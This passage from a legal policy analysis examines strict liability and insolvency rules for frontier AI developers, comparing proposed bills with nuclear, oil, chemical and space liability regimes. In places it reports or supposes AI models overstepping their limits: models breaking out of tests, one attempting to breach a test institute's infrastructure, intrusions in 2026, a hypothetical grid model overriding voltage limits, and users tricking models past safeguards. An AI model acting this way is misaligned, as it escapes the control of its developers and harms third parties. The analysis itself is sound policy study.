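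A user who orders an attack has not lost control of the model. But if the user had to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, the model acted outside the developer's limits, and the event trigger arguably applies. Zvi Mowshowitz's suggested exception for systems that someone has actively fooled would cover this case, but it would also give every developer a reason to argue that its system had been fooled.

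No trigger works well when control is lost slowly. Suppose a company lets AI agents take over its purchasing, then its hiring and then its computer security, until after three years the staff can no longer run the business without the agents or reliably overrule them. There was no break-in and perhaps no injury. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this case, because it requires "a single incident". A regulator could eventually say that the company had lost control, but would struggle to say when.

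More generally, the capability threshold doesn't distinguish between developers that lose control and developers that don't. It would apply to every company whose model had the capability, including one that had safely contained the model for years. That makes sense for a licence or a ban, but not for a penalty for losing control.

### Bright lines and judgement

A trigger can be automatic only if everyone can tell whether it has happened. Investors in catastrophe bonds accept an earthquake's magnitude because it is measured by seismologists, who have no stake in the result. In AI, the best evidence is usually in the developer's own logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its own monitoring first detected the July attack, but an event trigger would have applied to Anthropic only because Anthropic searched its own records.

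A clear threshold also makes it easier for companies to avoid the law. SB 53 and the ARCH Act both set theirs at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and a developer could stay just below that or find a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computing. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the threshold will probably always lag behind the technology.

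A flexible standard is harder to get around. In the UK bill, an improvement in a precursor skill is "material" if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. Regulations can set test scores, but these would be evidence, though "not conclusive evidence", of a material improvement, so a developer gains little by aiming just below them. However, the trigger isn't automatic, because someone has to hear the experts and decide.

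Existing texts mostly handle this by attaching mild or reversible consequences to vague triggers. Loss of control leads to a report under SB 53 and to a risk assessment under the EU's Code. Under the UK bill, the home secretary could issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that a skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. The direction would expire after six months unless renewed. If such a decision turns out to be wrong, the company can restart its work. A mistaken insolvency is much harder to undo, so automatic insolvency needs a more precise trigger than anyone has yet written.

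Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that a ban defined only by that outcome cannot take effect until the damage is done, and that "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) Hernandez thinks the law should instead name measurable precursors, such as the ability to copy itself or to deceive people systematically, and attach strict liability to those. The proposal is modelled on nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is slightly inexact, because inspectors use those quantities to plan their checks and no treaty makes them legal limits.

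Some readers replied that most proposed bans already use limits on computing power, and Hernandez conceded that the original claim was probably too broad. Others questioned the need for precision. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* had already questioned whether a vague definition is a problem, since the law often uses them. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter but might not survive a mistake about AGI. That is a good reason to ban too much at first, as another commenter suggested, and narrow the ban as knowledge improves. It is a weaker reason for precision, because a precise line can also be in the wrong place. One commenter cited the American ban on assault weapons, which listed features in detail, many of them cosmetic, but didn't cover more powerful hunting rifles.

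According to a commenter working in Tokyo, Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps the line between legal and illegal vague, punishes companies that break the spirit of the law, and publishes answers to companies' questions without being bound by those answers. A similar approach to AI might work for fines and orders, if companies trusted the regulator. It would not work for prison sentences, because people must be able to find out what is a crime before they do it.

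Hernandez's objection is weaker against liability than against bans. A developer that expects to pay for 100 deaths has a reason to take care before the first one, so a harm threshold can influence conduct even though it takes effect late. This incentive fails if the harm is large enough to destroy the courts, because nobody would be left to sue, prosecute or make an official finding. For disasters of that size, the government would have to stop the developer while the courts still worked, based on the model's capabilities rather than on harm it had already caused. The developer could then be bankrupted or imprisoned only for refusing to stop.

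## How would strict civil liability for AI developers work?

Strict civil liability is the oldest part of the proposal. Its trigger can be defined less precisely than the trigger for forced insolvency, because a court that awards damages by mistake can order the money repaid. Judges could impose strict liability on frontier developers by extending a rule that already covers explosives, or a legislature could impose it by statute.

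### From reservoirs to dynamite

In 1860 John Rylands, an English mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to block some old mine shafts under the site, and when the reservoir filled, water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule from that case, someone who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does escape, at least if this is an unusual use of the land.

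Judges already treated dangerous animals in much the same way. In *May v Burdett* (1846), a woman bitten by a monkey won damages without showing that its owner had guarded it badly, because the owner knew it attacked people. In most American states, the keeper of a tiger is liable for an attack even if the tiger had always been gentle, whereas the traditional rule makes a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew the dog was dangerous. These cases resemble loss of control more closely than dynamite does, because the danger comes from how the animal behaves. A developer whose model has already broken out of several tests is somewhat like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone.

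English courts have since narrowed the *Rylands* rule, and Australia's highest court absorbed it into negligence in 1994. The rule matters most in the United States, where lawyers usually look for it in the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of case law from the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They don't bind courts, but courts often follow them.

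Under the Second Restatement (1977), a judge weighs six factors:

- how high the risk of harm to people or property is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement (2010) has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under both versions a judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity meets the test, so a single ruling by a state's highest court could settle the question for that state. States differ. For example, the Texas Supreme Court rejected *Rylands* altogether in 1936.

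### Does frontier AI qualify?

No court is known to have applied these tests to a frontier developer. Gabriel Weil has argued since 2024 that training and deploying advanced AI should qualify, because nobody can reliably predict or control what the systems will do. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for changes that would make companies liable for their systems' conduct as well as for catastrophic risks. Weil is quoted in Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) warning that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a human could be prosecuted.

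Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, made a similar case about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting, which sometimes throws debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Guardrails on AI models are bound to be imperfect too, so some risk to other people's computers will remain whatever the developer does. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

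Weil and Porcaro's argument is strong on the size of the possible harm. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a risk can be highly significant because the harm would be enormous, even if it is unlikely. Developers would also struggle to claim that they never foresaw such harm, because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction, as Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

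The likelihood of physical harm is harder to show. The Restatements require much more than Porcaro's premise that AI creates "some degree of risk" that nobody can fully remove, which is also true of driving and surgery. METR's 44 documented incidents are good evidence that models often act outside their limits but weaker evidence that models will injure people, so a court would have to rely partly on predictions.

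The hardest factor is whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a railway yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable. A carefully maintained tank car rarely leaks, so Posner thought negligence law was enough to prevent such accidents.

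OpenAI could use that reasoning. The lapses behind the summer's intrusions, such as letting the test continue after the June alert, help a victim who sues for negligence. But they undermine the argument for strict liability, because they suggest that a more careful developer would have avoided the accident. Weil and Porcaro can reply that the legal test concerns the risk that remains even when everyone is careful. Porcaro mentions a model that tried to breach the test infrastructure of the UK's AI Security Institute. That is better evidence for strict liability than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the institute specialises in running such tests, although it is a single case of an attempted breach.

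Whether AI counts as being in common usage depends largely on which activity the judge looks at, because more than a billion people use AI but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The Third Restatement's commentary poses a problem for Weil and Porcaro here. It treats the transmission of electricity as common usage even if a single company does it, because wires run to most buildings and most people benefit from them. A developer could make the same argument about a popular chatbot, but not easily about an unreleased model that it has told to hack.

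The location factor made sense for a reservoir but has little meaning for software, except perhaps that a company could run a dangerous test on machines with no physical connection to the internet. AI's value to the community is a real obstacle to strict liability in states that use the Second Restatement, though the Third Restatement drops this factor. That value should not be decisive, because dynamite is valuable too, and strict liability lets a company continue the activity as long as it pays for the damage.

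Even a claimant who won on every factor might recover little. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage rather than financial loss or stolen data, which makes it poorly suited to all the incidents of summer 2026. In the hospital case, the families of the two patients could use it, but the hospitals would have to argue that corrupted records are damaged property. Claims over deliberate misuse would also be difficult, because American courts have mostly refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell handguns, reasoning that the danger lies in what buyers do with them.

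The doctrine therefore fits best when a developer tests an unreleased model for dangerous skills and the model physically harms a stranger, and worst when a released chatbot gives someone bad advice. A judge could sensibly draw a line between those two cases, but victims would have to wait years for a ruling.

### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's model bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so judges would not need to weigh any factors to decide whether these activities qualify. Because the bill covers development, it would, unlike product liability law, apply to a model that has never left the laboratory.

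A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out or directed a training run above the computing threshold and it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The threshold appears in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm.

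Under the bill, a developer is liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Victims don't have to prove a defect. The developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design, and the bill lists no defence for sabotage or natural disasters. This is close to absolute liability, although a court might still recognise some traditional defences because the bill refers to the common law.

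This reference to the common law could unintentionally help plaintiffs whose harm is below the bill's numerical thresholds, such as the families in the hospital case. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Institute's summary of the bill, says that frontier development counts as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. But the clause that declares it ultra-hazardous has no such limit, and another clause preserves all existing claims. The families could therefore argue that the legislature has settled the common-law question in their favour.

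All the frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. The chain includes anyone who built the base model, substantially fine-tuned it or released its weights, unless their contribution was too remote. A court divides the damages among them according to how much each contributed to the harm.

The five-year limit and foreseeability test for open models are an odd compromise, because the general strict liability clause has neither. Courts seem likely to read the open-model clause as an exception, in which case a developer that releases its model openly would face less liability than one that keeps it under control.

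The Act exempts everyone else, including cloud providers, universities, ordinary users, and companies that deploy a model or build it into their products. One drawback is that a small firm that deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model would probably owe nothing under the Act if it has never carried out a training run above the threshold, although victims could still sue it for negligence. Porcaro would assign liability differently, and might hold the hosting provider and the model's user jointly liable.

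Developers often use contracts to pass their liability on to customers. LawAI, a legal research group, has recommended that Congress consider limiting this practice. The ARCH Act would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. This wording seems too broad, because it could also void developers' liability insurance. A court would probably conclude that the drafters meant contracts with customers, but an insurer facing a billion-dollar claim would have a strong incentive to argue that its policy was void.

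Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm may sue, alone or as part of a class action, within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The word "violation" is odd here, since the bill doesn't forbid anything. Presumably the violation is the harm itself, in which case a developer that did everything right could face an unlimited penalty, which is the closest the bill comes to the severe rule.

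The bill has no criminal penalties and no insolvency rule. It also doesn't require developers to carry insurance or keep money in reserve, even though its findings describe harms too large for victims to absorb or insure against. A developer with few assets could therefore go on building frontier models, and its victims could win damages under strict liability that it couldn't pay.

### Could a chief executive have to pay?

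The bill doesn't mention executives, but its definition of a frontier developer might include them. The definition covers "any person" that controls the developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A chief executive who approves training runs and decides when to release a model seems to fit. The bill doesn't define "person", which in American statutes normally includes human beings.

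The next sentence of the definition supports this reading. It excludes passive investors, lenders and any individual board member "who does not exercise such managerial authority". If the definition covered only companies, it would not need to exclude individual board members, and the wording suggests that it includes a board member who does run things day to day.

American courts have accepted this kind of personal liability in other areas. In *New York v Shore Realty* (1985), a federal appeals court held a company officer personally liable for cleaning up a toxic waste site because the officer had managed it, without requiring proof of negligence. However, the federal clean-up statute expressly defines "person" to include individuals.

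There are also good arguments against the reading. The wording about control is standard in American business law, where it normally links parent companies with their subsidiaries. The Institute's summary describes those who would be liable as companies. The same sentence also covers any person that the developer controls through managerial authority. If "person" includes human beings, that arguably describes every engineer the developer employs, and a junior programmer could owe billions of dollars, which is the kind of result courts try to avoid.

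A court would probably limit the definition to companies, but this is uncertain enough that victims of a bankrupt developer would have good reason to sue an executive. If they won, the executive would owe the whole sum despite having done nothing wrong. The company could lawfully promise to cover the executive's losses, because it is itself a frontier developer, but that promise would be worth little once the company was insolvent. A legislature should either impose personal liability explicitly or add a definition that rules it out.

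### A $4 billion claim

Suppose a company called Alder trains a base model. A second frontier developer, Birch, fine-tunes it to run electricity networks and licenses it to a power company. The model overrides its voltage limits, which ruins equipment and starts fires in thousands of homes and factories. Nobody is hurt, but the property damage totals $4 billion. Alder has $60 billion in assets and Birch has $500 million.

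The damage exceeds the Act's $1 billion threshold, so the owners don't have to show that either developer made a mistake. They can't sue the power company under the Act, because it only deployed the model.

Since Alder and Birch are jointly and severally liable, the owners collect the full $4 billion from Alder, which then seeks reimbursement from Birch. A court finds that Birch's fine-tuning contributed 70% of the harm and Alder's base model 30%, so Birch should bear $2.8 billion and Alder $1.2 billion. But Birch can pay only its $500 million, assuming it has no other creditors. Alder ends up paying $3.5 billion, $2.3 billion more than its share.

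If each company owed only its own share, the owners would receive $1.2 billion from Alder and $500 million from Birch, and lose the remaining $2.3 billion. Joint and several liability moves that loss to Alder. This is hard on Alder, but gives it a reason to check who is building on its model and whether they could pay for an accident. It might refuse to license the model to a company as small as Birch. It could also require Birch to cover Alder's losses, because the ban on indemnities doesn't apply between frontier developers, but Birch's promise can't be worth more than its assets.

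Birch is exempt, however, if it has never carried out a training run above the threshold. Alder then pays the whole $4 billion and cannot recover any of it from Birch under the Act, though it could still sue under ordinary law if, for example, it could show that Birch had been negligent. Even if both companies are jointly liable, the owners may not be fully compensated. If Alder had only $1 billion in assets, it would pay that, Birch would pay $500 million, and the owners would bear the remaining $2.5 billion.

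The attorney general could also ask for an uncapped civil penalty, because the accident disrupted critical infrastructure. If Alder were poor, a large penalty might leave less money for the owners' claims. The bill doesn't specify who should be paid first.

### Other ways to write the rule

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would set the level of liability by the type of system. Strict, joint and several liability would apply to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, all three together. A developer would face only ordinary fault-based liability if it showed that its system is weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or is demonstrably safe and controllable. For most of these exceptions, which lawyers call safe harbours, an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's evidence. A self-driving car,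 for example, is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing rules.

This plan is attractive because a developer has to gather evidence of safety before an accident rather than after one. It would also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. Aguirre's reason is that lawsuits take years and will probably end in fines too small to matter to these companies. The careful developer in the hospital case would have to pay, but its leaders would not be personally liable. Aguirre doesn't expect liability to be enough for large-scale risks, and also wants licensing and limits on computing power.

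The AI LEAD Act is a more conventional product liability bill. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley announced it on 30 September 2025, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), and they were mostly thinking of children harmed by chatbots. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. A claimant could sue over negligent design, negligent failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability on the last ground is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

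The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is less favorable to claimants in cases of loss of control. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). A model that exceeds its limits looks rather like such a product, but the bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a breakout would probably count as a design defect. A claimant who pleaded negligent design would usually have to prove that a reasonable, safer design was available. The defect must also exist when the product is sold or distributed, which seems to exclude internal tests.

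The bill's rules on who may sue are also puzzling. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, and its definition of harm includes financial injury, but only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general may bring a case, so Hugging Face apparently could not. The bill takes the opposite approach to the ARCH Act on insolvency. If the developer can't pay, the company that deployed the model can be liable in its place. In the electricity example, homeowners could sue the power company if the developers had gone bankrupt and the model was defective.

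Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, deals more directly with agents. The Act would let third parties sue developers more easily, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking uses a fault standard, making developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

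The Future of Life Institute has also drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It has no harm threshold, so it could cover the hospital case, and it applies to deployers and distributors as well as developers. The claimant must prove a defect, and the bill lists factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person had a real ability to understand the model's actions and override them in time to prevent the harm, so an off switch that nobody could realistically use would not protect the developer from liability. Developers would have to keep their logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This bill does define "person" to include individuals, so the argument for a chief executive's personal liability is stronger than under the ARCH Act, though only if the model was defective.

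| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who may sue | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Strict | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm; the state attorney general | A frontier model caused harm above a threshold |
| Aguirre's graded liability | Strict for autonomous, general and highly capable systems; ordinary fault in a safe harbour; gross negligence or wilful misconduct for executives | Not specified | The system caused the harm; against executives, their serious fault as well |
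| AI LEAD Act | Negligence for design and warnings; strict for broken promises and dangerous defects | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect, and that it caused the harm |
| CLAIM Act | Strict | Third parties whom an agent harms | The developer's agent caused the harm |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Defect, under each state's existing law | Anyone with a product liability claim under state law | The model was defective and the defect caused the harm |

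The Trump administration also prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He was defending existing law, not calling for strict liability.

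## How do existing strict liability regimes handle rare disasters?

The ARCH Act would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes without ensuring they could pay. Older strict liability rules for dangerous industries usually include a source of payment, such as insurance, an industry levy or government money. The rules for reactors, oil wells, chemical plants and satellites arrange payment in different ways, and some have served victims much better than others.

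### Nuclear power

According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress passed the act in 1957 to make sure money would be available to the public after a bad reactor accident. It also wanted to attract companies that might otherwise have stayed out of the industry for fear of enormous claims. The first version combined $60 million of private insurance, the most then available, with a government promise of up to $500 million more, and it capped liability at that total.

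The nuclear industry now funds compensation for accidents at large reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of whose reactor had the accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to $15.0 billion. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability.

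Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so the law has to make sure that they can afford it. They owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, which spreads full payment over almost seven years. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC can accept smaller instalments from a company with several reactors if the standard amount would cause "undue financial hardship", but the company must later pay the difference with interest. The NRC can also guarantee the payments. A federal agency may therefore help companies stay solvent after a disaster so that they can keep paying, whereas automatic insolvency would close the company that had the accident.

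The reactor's owner also pays for other companies' mistakes. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the compensation still comes from the reactor owners' insurance. Lawyers call this channelling. It saves victims from working out whom to sue and suppliers from buying overlapping insurance, but it gives a supplier less reason to check its valves.

The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the US, is only partly a strict liability law. After most accidents, whether victims have to prove fault depends on state law. The plant's owner gives up the defence that it was not at fault only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Even then, the owner can argue that a victim failed to limit the loss or caused the accident deliberately.

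The NRC refused to make that declaration after Three Mile Island, but insurers paid anyway. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Of the roughly $71 million that insurers paid, Arceneaux and colleagues count $29 million as expenses rather than compensation. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, which Price-Anderson did not cover. The NRC now requires owners to insure separately against cleanup costs.

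No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so the second is untested. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 suggests the second layer could be too small. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage above $200 billion. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without fault and without a cap. The government then kept TEPCO in business with public money and took majority control of it in 2012. If a similar accident released radiation from three reactors at an American site, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion. Congress has committed to finding a way to compensate victims for damage above that limit, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

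### Oil

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and limits on liability (Congressional Research Service, 2010). A company can escape liability by proving that an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party was the sole cause of the spill. Fishermen and hotel owners can claim income they lose when oil damages fisheries or beaches they don't own, whereas the businesses near California's gas leak recovered nothing under ordinary negligence law.

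The operator of an offshore well must pay all the clean-up costs, but the law caps its liability for other damages. The cap was $75 million at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, and BOEM, the federal bureau that manages offshore energy, has since raised it to about $167.8 million. A trust fund, financed mainly by a fee on oil, can pay claims above the cap. In 2010 the fund could pay up to $1 billion per incident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

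A company loses the liability cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or violation of a federal safety rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with officials, as testimony by the Congressional Research Service explains. An AI law could usefully copy the reporting condition, because developers hold most of the evidence and their victims may not notice an intrusion.

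On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men, and oil escaped for almost three months. Under pressure from the Obama administration, BP set up a $20 billion compensation fund. It then waived its $75 million liability cap, as Insurance Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010) reported that October. The waiver probably cost BP little, because a judge found in 2014 that the company had been grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway.

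BP estimated that the disaster had cost it $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax by July 2016 (BP (2016)). Reuters later put the total at about $65 billion. Some of this went to fines and clean-up, which the liability cap never covered, but BP also paid damage claims far above the cap. A smaller driller could not have paid this much. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider what would have happened if BP had refused to fund the response or set up a claims process. BP is still paying, including another $1.2 billion in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. If the law had made BP insolvent in 2010, fishermen would have had to compete with its lenders and suppliers for its remaining assets, and BP's later profits might not have been available to them.

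The criminal cases were much harsher on the company than on its staff. BP pleaded guilty to 14 counts, including 11 of felony manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty, Is Sentenced to Pay Record*. The court sentenced it to $4 billion in fines and penalties and five years of probation, during which outside monitors checked its safety and ethics.

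Prosecutors charged four BP employees, none of them from the onshore chain of command for the well, and nobody went to prison (Insurance Journal (2016)). Two of the four, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, were the supervisors on the rig and had allegedly misread a pressure test. Each faced 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter and 11 of involuntary manslaughter. Scientific American's *Ex-BP Supervisors Win Dismissal of Some Manslaughter Charges* reported that a judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter charges because the statute didn't cover well site leaders like them. An appeals court agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the involuntary manslaughter charges. A Justice Department spokesman said circumstances had changed since the original charges, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case*.

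Vidrine and Kaluza each still faced one misdemeanour charge, for negligent pollution. Vidrine pleaded guilty and received 10 months' probation (Associated Press (2016)). Kaluza went to trial, where the defence pointed to broken safety equipment that Kaluza had not known about, and the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. A jury also cleared the third employee, the executive David Rainey, of playing down the size of the spill. The fourth, the engineer Kurt Mix, pleaded guilty to a minor charge after a court overturned his conviction for mishandling evidence.

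In its guilty plea, BP admitted that its two supervisors had negligently caused the 11 deaths, but no court convicted either of them of doing so. A company may admit its employees' negligence to end a case, even if a jury would not necessarily agree.

### Chemicals

On the night of 2 December 1984, a tank at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The official death toll eventually passed 5,000, and other estimates are several times higher. An Indian company ran the factory, but the American corporation Union Carbide owned just over half of that company.

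India had no special liability scheme for an accident like the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. Its parliament gave the government the sole right to sue for the victims, and the government claimed more than $3 billion. In February 1989, before any court had tried the claims, the Supreme Court approved a settlement in which Union Carbide paid $470 million. More than 500,000 people eventually received compensation, so the settlement averaged less than $1,000 each before interest. Union Carbide survived, and Dow Chemical bought it in 2001. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement and criticised the government for never buying the insurance that the court had ordered in 1991 to cover later claims.

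By the time of the settlement, India already had one of the world's harshest liability rules. The Supreme Court set it in December 1986 in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India*, after oleum, a very strong form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a factory in Delhi. A business that carries on a hazardous activity must compensate everyone its accidents harm, and it can't use any of the exceptions in *Rylands v Fletcher*, such as an act of God or sabotage by a stranger. Damages should also rise with the size and wealth of the business, so that they act as a deterrent. Under this rule, which is closer to the severe rule than anything in American tort law, the careful developer in the hospital case might owe well over $500 million simply because it has $40 billion.

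The *Mehta* rule did little to help Bhopal's victims because their claims were settled, so no court used it to set their damages. In 1991, India passed a more modest law requiring businesses that handled hazardous substances to carry insurance and pay small fixed sums without proof of fault, originally 25,000 rupees for a death. Victims could still sue for more.

The criminal cases took even longer. The 1989 settlement ended them, but the Supreme Court revived them two years later. In 1996 it reduced the main charge from culpable homicide to causing death by negligence, which carried at most two years in prison. A court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian former managers, including the local company's chairman, in June 2010. It sentenced each to two years in prison and released them on bail the same day.

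Union Carbide's chief executive, Warren Anderson, never stood trial. Police arrested him when he arrived in Bhopal a few days after the leak, but he got bail within hours and left the country. An Indian court declared him a fugitive in 1992, and the United States rejected an extradition request in 2004. He died in 2014. A country whose citizens die because of an American company's AI system could have the same difficulty bringing the company's executives to trial.

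### Space

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for any damage it does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. If the object hits a satellite, the claimant has to prove fault. States that take part in a launch are jointly and severally liable, including any that only pay for it or provide the site. The only defence is that the claimant state, or the people it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. Liability has no cap, and governments bring claims against other governments even if the space object belonged to a private company.

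On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large, thinly populated area. Nobody was hurt. Canada spent about C$14 million on finding and removing the debris and claimed about C$6 million of that, mostly for costs it would not otherwise have had. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. No other state is known to have made a formal claim under the 1972 Space Liability Convention.

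Cosmos 954 is the closest of these accidents to the intrusions of summer 2026, because in both cases a machine escaped its maker's control and a third party had to pay for the clean-up. Canada also faced a legal problem similar to Hugging Face's. The treaty defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, so the Soviet Union could dispute whether search costs counted. Canada argued that the radioactive debris made its land unfit for use. Absolute liability did little to resolve this dispute, because it removes only the question of fault.

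### Would the company survive?

| | Nuclear power (US) | Offshore oil (US) | Chemicals (India) | Space (1972 treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The reactor's owner, including for suppliers' mistakes | The company responsible for the well | The business that carries on the hazardous activity | The launching state |
| Defences | Depend on state law; very few after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Act of God, act of war, unconnected third party | None of the *Rylands* exceptions | The claimant's own gross negligence or intent |
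| Cap | About $16.3 billion per incident | None on clean-up; $167.8 million on other damages, unless the company loses the cap | None | None |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, plus contributions from all large reactors | Yes, or other proof of funds | Since 1991 | Not in the treaty |
| Public fund | None set aside; Congress decides | Trust fund, mostly from a fee on oil | Relief fund under the 1991 law | The state's own budget |
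| Personal criminal exposure | Knowing and wilful breaches of safety rules | Manslaughter and negligent pollution | Causing death by negligence | Not in the treaty |

None of the companies responsible for these accidents closed because of what it owed to victims, though a liability cap was not always the reason. The nuclear rules are designed to protect reactor owners, but the owner of Three Mile Island still nearly went bankrupt from losing a reactor and having to clean it up. BP was rich enough to pay what it owed, and India settled with Union Carbide for a small sum. The space treaty makes states liable, and they can raise taxes to pay for damage.

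Strict liability exists mainly to compensate people, so it makes sense that legislators look for someone who will be able to pay. Automatic insolvency would leave the company unable to pay all its victims, and a legislature that wanted it would need another source of money for them. But a company's survival doesn't guarantee compensation. Union Carbide stayed in business for years after a Bhopal settlement that gave most victims very little.

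Congress capped reactor owners' liability because it wanted private companies to build reactors, and the industry still says it would not build new ones without the cap. This is evidence that investors demanded a cap, not that a cap makes reactors safe. A legislature that wanted fewer companies to train frontier models would have no reason to cap their liability.

American nuclear law also has an arrangement that seems almost the opposite of the severe rule. The Department of Energy covers the full accident liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, up to the legal limit of $16.6 billion, so an accident doesn't bankrupt them. Their employees and directors can face criminal charges, but only for what the Congressional Research Service describes as "knowingly and willfully" breaking safety rules.

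### Trout's proposal for AI

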